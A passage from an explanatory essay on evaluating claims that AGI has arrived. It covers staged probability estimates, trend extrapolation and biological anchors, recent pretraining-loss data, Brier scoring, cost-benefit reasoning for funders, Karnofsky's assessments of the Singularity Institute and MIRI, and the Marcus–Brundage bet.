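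Multiplication is still valid here, because the probability of several things all happening is the product of their probabilities, provided each probability assumes the earlier things have happened. The mistakes lie in the inputs, or in treating a step as necessary when it isn't. A list of stages at least lets other people criticize those inputs. For example, a critic can argue that a system might not need long-term memory, which would be hard to do if the forecaster had said only "17%". Optimists can misuse lists too. Ten independent routes to AGI with a 10% chance each would give a 65% chance that at least one works, which is a good reason to ask whether the routes are really independent and whether each deserves 10%.

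The estimate is worth making both ways, once in stages and once as a single judgement. If the two answers are far apart, one of the inputs is wrong, and you usually learn more from looking for the error than from either number.

### When a trend can be extended

Many estimates of when AGI will arrive extend a trend, which makes sense only if the remaining work is the same kind that produced the trend. Armstrong and colleagues distinguished grind (progress through effort) from insight (progress through a new idea), and gave Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as the extreme case of grind. Thousands of engineers worked on different parts of the problem, so their individual delays and successes averaged out, which can't happen when progress depends on a single missing idea.

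They saw the difference between grind and insight as one of degree, and they didn't think a forecast based on effort is automatically more accurate. Its author first has to show that no new idea is needed. They thought the plan to scan and simulate a human brain was one of the few with a convincing case for this.

AI has since blurred the distinction, because Claude helped to find the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, their example of a problem that needs insight. If companies can use computing power to search for ideas, they will begin to solve some problems with resources that used to need insight. This is a reason to widen the range of dates, mostly toward earlier dates, but we can't tell from this which missing ideas a search will find.

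Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still have appeared. Moore's law does well on this test because small changes that would have broken it are hard to think of. They are less impressed by the economist Robin Hanson's model, which predicts the next great economic transformation from the dates of earlier ones, such as farming and industry. Those dates could easily have been different if the climate had changed or Europe had had less coal.

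In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a defender of trend forecasts pointed to Moore's law, economic growth and the spread of solar panels. Those trends lasted, but people remember them because they lasted. Another participant made a better case for extrapolation by arguing that predictions of a trend's end have an even worse record, because all trends end but it is hard to know when.

### Biological anchors

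Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report is probably the most careful attempt to turn trends into a date. It forecasts "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world roughly as much as the Industrial Revolution did, though people often discuss it as a forecast of AGI. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, and then when someone could afford it.

The brain served as a guide to the size of the system. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains one version, in which the model has about 10^15 parameters, 10,000 times as many as GPT-3. Training it takes about *H* × 10^30 operations, where *H* is the "horizon", the number of seconds before the system gets feedback on how well it has done. The horizon is one second for a slot machine but might be ten years, or about 300 million seconds, for starting a company. The choice of *H* can therefore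 change the estimated number of operations by a factor of 300 million, and nobody knew which value was right.

The forecast also required estimates of how fast computation was getting cheaper, how fast spending was growing, and how fast better methods were reducing the computation required, which is usually called algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the main error to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had acknowledged that she spent the least time on this part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard had halved about every 16 months.

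Progress in language models seems to have been much faster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the halving time: 6, 7½ and 8 months. One of them is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

A simplified calculation shows how much the rate of improvement in methods matters. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train. If *H* is 1,000, the target is 10^33, which is 10 billion times as much, or about 33 doublings. Suppose that cheaper chips and higher spending double the available computation every year from 2020. If better methods halve the requirement every three years, available computation reaches it in about 2045. If they halve it every eight months, with the same assumptions about the brain, the horizon and the budget, that happens in about 2033.

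The published forecast centred on the 2050s. In March 2026 the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) judged that this no longer seemed plausible, and that serious discussion now covered dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s. It also said the report had been right on most of the points critics had attacked, including the importance of scale. The verdict on the parameter is more secure than the verdict on the date, because it rests on measurements, while the verdict on the date compares one forecast with newer ones and could still turn out to be wrong.

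Even those measurements are not settled. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025, at a scale thousands of times smaller than GPT-3. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the halving time was about 13 months. Hernandez and Brown had kept the data fixed, so their method could not have detected the gain from better data, which was the larger of the two. That may be partly why their figure misled Cotra.

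Some readers instead suspect social pressure. A commenter on the 2026 account suggests that it had more or less settled the answer in advance, and that if the rate of progress had been faster, another input would have been changed to keep the date respectable. Someone replies that Cotra had only one study to work from, and so had little freedom to choose. But when Cotra later moved the date closer, about five other changes to the model accounted for most of the shift, so there had been some freedom. The suspicion is nearly impossible to test, but a forecaster can reduce it by fixing and publishing the inputs before calculating the date.

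### Is pretraining speeding up?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) proposed this loss as a measure that companies could share when setting safety limits. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 80% and 10%, its loss on them is (0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30) / 3, or 1.07.

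Cotra, who now works at METR, examined the figures with two colleagues in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). They fitted two connected straight lines to the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing between fell by about 2% a year, then by about 14% a year.

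The break is striking, but the exact ratio is uncertain, because thirteen points are few for fitting two lines. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR now gives a range of four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. A line with a bend also always fits at least as well as one without. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, a separate study of AI progress, guards against this better by comparing how well trend lines predict data that wasn't used to fit them. Three of its four measures showed an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, while a single straight line was best for the fourth.

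The data are also in doubt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. A token that contains more text is harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. That could make the early trend look too flat. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the whole curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

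A larger problem is that the loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the later model could do far more. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises on problems. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes the same point about Anthropic's models and says that loss doesn't depend on that stage at all. Techkoll reports that two capability indexes show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Using the factor of seven to predict an earlier date for AGI would therefore assume a connection between loss and capability that the previous three years don't support.

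Even if the break is real, it could be temporary. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of delayed research and spare computing power at once. This explanation fits what Greg Brockman said about a model finished around March 2026. But it does badly on the test Armstrong and colleagues recommend, because with slightly different luck at one company, the break would have come in another year or not at all. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, which is some evidence against a cause confined to OpenAI.

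Both explanations predict the steep fall in loss that has already happened, so that fall is weak evidence for choosing between them. If the acceleration lasts, the loss should drop by roughly another 0.15 in a year, but if OpenAI was catching up, the drop should shrink towards 0.02. Suppose a reader thinks the two explanations are equally likely, and that a drop of 0.15 is five times as probable if the acceleration lasts. On seeing that drop, the reader should raise their probability of a lasting acceleration from 50% to 83%.

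### Keeping score

Estimates like these improve only if people write them down before they know the answer. A useful record has the exact claim, the date, the prior and the cases it came from, the likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, and the result that would settle the matter. For example:

> As of 6 December 2026, there is a 55% probability that a model released in November 2027 will have a loss at least 0.09 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, calculated in the same way on the same data. The forecast counts only if OpenAI publishes that loss by the end of 2027.

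The threshold is about halfway between the two predictions. The last sentence matters because a forecaster could otherwise treat silence as a success.

The usual way to grade a set of such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950:

*Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (f − o)²*

*N* is the number of forecasts, *f* is the probability given to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The best score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

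Suppose a forecaster gave 70% to an event that happened, and 20% and 90% to two that didn't. The squared errors are 0.09, 0.04 and 0.81, and their average is 0.31. That is worse than the 0.25 the forecaster would have scored by saying 50% each time, because one overconfident forecast outweighed two decent ones.

Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and a worse score of 0.30 by saying 100%. But comparing people's scores is fair only if the events they forecast were similarly difficult, and a few forecasts aren't enough to tell skill from luck.

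When an event is rare, a reader who rules it out can score almost as well as one who gives it the right probability. Suppose one of 200 claims about a route to general intelligence is right. A reader who gave every claim 0.5% would get a Brier score of 0.004975, and one who gave every claim 0% would get 0.005. But the second reader could never have recognised the correct claim, because odds of zero stay at zero whatever the evidence multiplies them by. It is therefore better to score people on intermediate outcomes that will be known soon and could reasonably go either way, such as whether a result will survive a held-out test next year.

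## What should one do about a claim that is neither shown nor refuted?

What to do about a claim depends on both how likely it is to be true and how bad each possible mistake would be. In an early example from the charity evaluator GiveWell (2010), co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that artificial intelligence carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he didn't think donors should choose the Singularity Institute, a small charity working on those risks. People also act on possibilities they consider unlikely, as when a family buys fire insurance.

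How people invest can also show what they believe. After Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) looked at real interest rates, or interest rates after inflation. Economists expect these to rise if explosive growth is coming, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. Investors weren't behaving as if they expected such growth. This is better evidence about growth than about AGI, since a system could meet some definitions of AGI and still change the economy slowly.

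### What each mistake costs

| Who decides | Cost of backing a false claim | Cost of ignoring a true one | A cheap first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | The money, and the other projects it could have paid for | An important method arrives late, or in less careful hands | Pay for one test |
| Regulator | Rules that hold back useful products for no benefit | A dangerous system reaches the public without safeguards | Require companies to report test results |
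| Journalist | Misled readers, and free advertising for the company | Readers who are unprepared for a major change | Report the definition used and who checked the result |
| Researcher | Years spent on a dead end | Years spent on methods that are already out of date | Spend a few weeks trying to replicate the result |

Two people can agree that a claim has a 2% chance of being true and reasonably act differently. A regulator may not be able to undo the harm from a dangerous system, so even a small chance can justify asking for tests. A researcher deciding whether to build a career on the claim has more reason to wait for better evidence, because they have only one career to commit.

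Suppose, using invented numbers, that a funder sees a 2% chance that a company's method will lead to AGI, as the company claims. Investing would cost $50 million. If the claim is true, the funder values the result at $1 billion. If it is false, the funder loses the investment. An outside laboratory could test the method first for $500,000. A method that would lead to AGI would pass the test 90% of the time, and one that would not would pass 5% of the time.

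If the funder invests at once, the expected gain in millions of dollars is

*0.02 × 1,000 − 50 = −30*

If the funder pays for the test and invests only after a pass, there is a 1.8% chance that the method is sound and passes, and a 4.9% chance that it is unsound and passes anyway. The expected gain is

*0.018 × 1,000 − 0.067 × 50 − 0.5 = 14.15*

So the test is worth funding, but the large investment is not worth making at the current odds. A pass would raise the probability to about 27%, well above the 5% at which investing becomes worthwhile. But the test is valuable only because its result could change the decision. If unsound methods also passed 90% of the time, a pass would leave the probability at 2%, and the funder would have wasted $500,000 on the test.

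### Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Institute wanted to work out how to give an AGI goals that would be good for humanity. It hoped to build such a "Friendly" AGI itself, or to supply the theory to whoever did. In 2012 Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell still didn't recommend it, although he considered reducing the risk of human extinction a promising cause. He had three main objections to its plans:

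- A supposedly Friendly AGI would be extremely dangerous. Even if 100 of the best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.
- The institute assumed that an AGI would be an agent, which acts to achieve a goal. Karnofsky expected a tool more like Google Maps, which compares routes and displays the best one but leaves the decision to the user.
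- The plan depended on a sudden jump to AGI. He thought less general AI would probably change the world first and make the institute's theory irrelevant.

He also doubted the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements and no clear measures of its success, and it had lost $118,803 to theft against an annual budget of $541,080.

Some supporters told Karnofsky that the institute deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny, because so much was at stake. He rejected this as a form of "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance of building AGI from a one-in-a-billion chance, yet if AGI is worth $10 trillion, the first would seem to justify spending $10 million and the second only $10,000. Supporters of thousands of other projects could also make the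 same argument. Karnofsky noted that the institute's most prominent members, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, rejected the argument too.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director at the time, replied that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the institute hadn't answered clearly. He listed reforms since September 2011, such as a strategic plan, monthly progress reports and having several people check the bank accounts. Yudkowsky said these reforms would have been impossible without more money. Muehlhauser disagreed, pointing out that many were cheap and came from a beginner's guide to running a charity.

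The two sides didn't settle the question about tools. Yudkowsky had argued in an earlier essay that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. Karnofsky found this vague, since existing software calculated without any goal of its own.

Karnofsky was right about the organisation, as its director conceded, although many of the reforms had begun before Karnofsky wrote. He was about half right about tools. The first widely used language models mostly answered questions. Researchers could also experiment on them as they improved, which he had thought much safer than relying on theory. But companies then connected the same kind of model to software that lets it act, because customers wanted work done. His 90% figure can't be scored, since nobody has switched on an AGI after supposedly proving it Friendly.

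### Open Philanthropy's review

The institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and focused on mathematical research. By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which had made the risks of advanced AI one of its main causes. Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers.

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best recent work and received five papers or results. Two of four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and one or two outside academics reviewed each of the first four. MIRI hadn't yet written up the fifth, so it presented that result in person to Christiano and Open Philanthropy staff member Daniel Dewey. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research would make AI safer.

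The reviewers found most of the work competent but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. If MIRI was right, the reviewers' reaction was weak evidence against the research. But a group with poor results could make the same prediction, so the reaction wasn't evidence for the research either, even though MIRI had predicted it.

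Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, about a sixth of the amount it had considered. It was unsure of its verdict because few people were qualified to judge the work, and it wanted some researchers to pursue unusual approaches. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early writing on how to give AI the right goals and to compensate MIRI's staff for time spent on the review. MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date.

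Open Philanthropy's next grant to MIRI was much larger, at $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). The fifth result, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved, had since received a very positive review from an outside machine-learning researcher. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had also worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement because it had made few other grants in the field, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017). Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, lists a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years.

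The advisers' doubts have held up well. Deep learning produced today's leading systems within ten years, and in 2024 MIRI itself moved its main effort from technical research to communication and policy. Two of the advisers, Amodei and Olah, later co-founded Anthropic, so they knew deep learning well but may also have been inclined to favour it. The theory could still matter for later systems, and a small first grant was a sensible way to act on an uncertain verdict. But Open Philanthropy made continued support depend on seeing "a stronger case" within two or three years. It didn't say what result would count, which made the condition easy to meet.

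### Milestones and prizes

A funder who pays in stages can write the condition into the contract. In the invented example, the first $500,000 would pay for the test, the next $5 million would depend on a pass, and the rest would depend on others replicating the result. The milestones work best if they resemble Heilmeier's "exams" and test the step that is still unsolved. The first stage also has to be long enough for an unfamiliar method to produce results, especially since reviewers may undervalue new ideas.

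When a prize is offered, the competitors bear the cost of failure. ARC Prize (2026) offered $37,500 for the best open-source programs for playing the ARC-AGI-3 games by 30 June 2026, and judged them on hidden games. The prize money was less than the $49,791 that ARC Prize spent on its most expensive test run of GPT-6 Astra. The winning entry, by Tufa Labs, used a small open model that wrote and ran Python programs to work out each game.

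Because the entries were open, other people could see which parts were useful. Tufa Labs reported that hand-designed tools made its model worse. The second-place program lets users turn off individual features to measure their effect, and the third-place program got its best score with all its extra components turned off. A closed competition could have rewarded the same programs without anyone learning this.

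But the open-source condition excludes closed systems such as Astra, so the winning score doesn't show what the best AI can do. Prizes also favour competitors who can afford to work for months without pay, and they suit problems with a clear score.

### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

People can also limit both mistakes by agreeing in advance on a threshold for changing their minds. On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising language models, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They listed ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* and agreed that doing eight of them would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

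If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident to expect a gain. But both men have promised to donate their share whoever wins, so the result affects only the choice of charity. The odds are therefore weaker evidence of their beliefs than they seem.

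A panel of judges acceptable to both sides will decide. Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count. Each task should require no more than roughly $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

| Task | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Unclear, because the best models still misread some pictures |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about it | Probably close, but "reliably" needs a test |
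| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Probably close, though one invention would spoil the result |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games, but they are small puzzles |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Similar to the obituaries |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Models write long programs, but it is hard to show that any program has no bugs |
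| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help | Far from settled, and partly a matter of taste |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help | The same |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | The Navier–Stokes proof is a candidate if mathematics counts |
| Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof |

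On 3 September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof five days later, so his remark is out of date for the last two tasks. *2025 in AI predictions* includes an earlier, also cautious forecast by Marcus that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

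Brundage loses the bet if AI fails more than two of the tasks, so AI will have to write an outstanding book, write an outstanding screenplay or make a major discovery, even if it does everything else on the list. An early crowd forecast, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, but that figure is now too old to rely on. A win for Marcus wouldn't show that AGI doesn't exist, because the two men agreed only on what success would mean, and most people with general intelligence couldn't do eight of these tasks.

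### Moving the goalposts

When Marcus answered Huang's announcement by pointing to the ten tasks, the consultancy Forrester accused him of moving the goalposts. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that Marcus had helped Hendrycks and colleagues write a different definition of AGI, and that several of the tasks are closer to superintelligence.

The second point is fair, but the accusation is weak. Marcus published the tasks 20 months before Astra's release, so he didn't invent them to exclude it. Forrester also doesn't show that Astra meets the other definition. If it did, and Marcus then insisted that only the tasks counted, he would be moving the goalposts.

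A standard can also be too low. Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria in August 2025, a year before Astra. But the first of its four stages of AGI only requires a system to be effective in one specific domain and under close supervision, which is an odd standard for general intelligence. Forrester also puts Astra barely over the threshold on two of its three criteria, and it sells advice to companies that want to prepare for AGI.

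The mathematician Daniel Litt gave a better example of how to respond when a test turns out to be poor. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, who had helped correct the scaling formula for language models, that by 2030 AI wouldn't be able to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics* without human help. Litt staked $750 against Besiroglu's $250. He conceded in August 2026, after OpenAI announced that Astra had produced new results on several long-standing problems.

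No AI had yet met the terms, but Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* quotes Litt as expecting one to do so very soon. He also said he had wrongly assumed that an AI able to write one such paper could write any of them, whereas the models were doing excellent work in only a small part of mathematics. The test was therefore a worse measure of general mathematical ability than he had thought.

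Litt accepted that he had lost before he criticised the test. Someone moving the goalposts denies that the old result matters and asks for something harder, often without saying what would be enough. It helps to ask whether a critic would have made the same complaint if the AI had failed.

People can also repair a test before anyone knows the result. Litt raised concerns about the mathematical task in the Marcus–Brundage bet, because a proof may rely on other theorems that nobody has yet put into a form a computer can check. The published terms now limit the task to proofs whose background is already available or needs little extra reading, and require success on 20 papers out of 20. The change is public and doesn't depend on how any particular system performed.

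### A procedure for a new claim

Suppose a start-up announces "the first true AGI", citing a new memory design and a score of 92% on a public reasoning test.

1. Rewrite the announcement as something that could turn out false, with a definition of AGI, a named version of the system and a deadline. The company says AGI has arrived, but its evidence is about a design, so at best it supports a claim to have found a route.
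2. Choose similar past claims before looking up how they turned out. Other new designs announced with a high puzzle score are a closer match than the Dartmouth proposal.
3. Ask which problem is still unsolved and what result would make the company give up. Here, the memory should let the system keep learning for months, so ask for evidence of that.
4. If the company says that mathematics guarantees success, check that the theorem applies to a machine it can afford to run.
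5. Find out what the 92% measures, which harness the company used, how many versions it tried and whether the questions could have been in the training data.
6. Look for a score on held-out questions from an outside laboratory, and for an ablation that replaces the new memory with an ordinary one.
7. Read any public reviews for specific faults, and don't treat a paper's acceptance as a verdict on whether the system is AGI.
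8. Look for experts who have no stake in the company and have used the system themselves. Count people who rely on the same demonstration as one source.
9. Write down a starting probability and a likelihood ratio for each separate piece of evidence. If you start at 1 in 200 and the public score has a ratio of 2, the claim that the design leads to AGI has about a 1% chance of being true.
10. List what you could do and what each mistake would cost, then look for a cheap action whose result could change your decision. A funder might pay for the outside test and the ablation. Before seeing the results, write down what would justify a larger investment, what would end your interest, and when you will look at the claim again.
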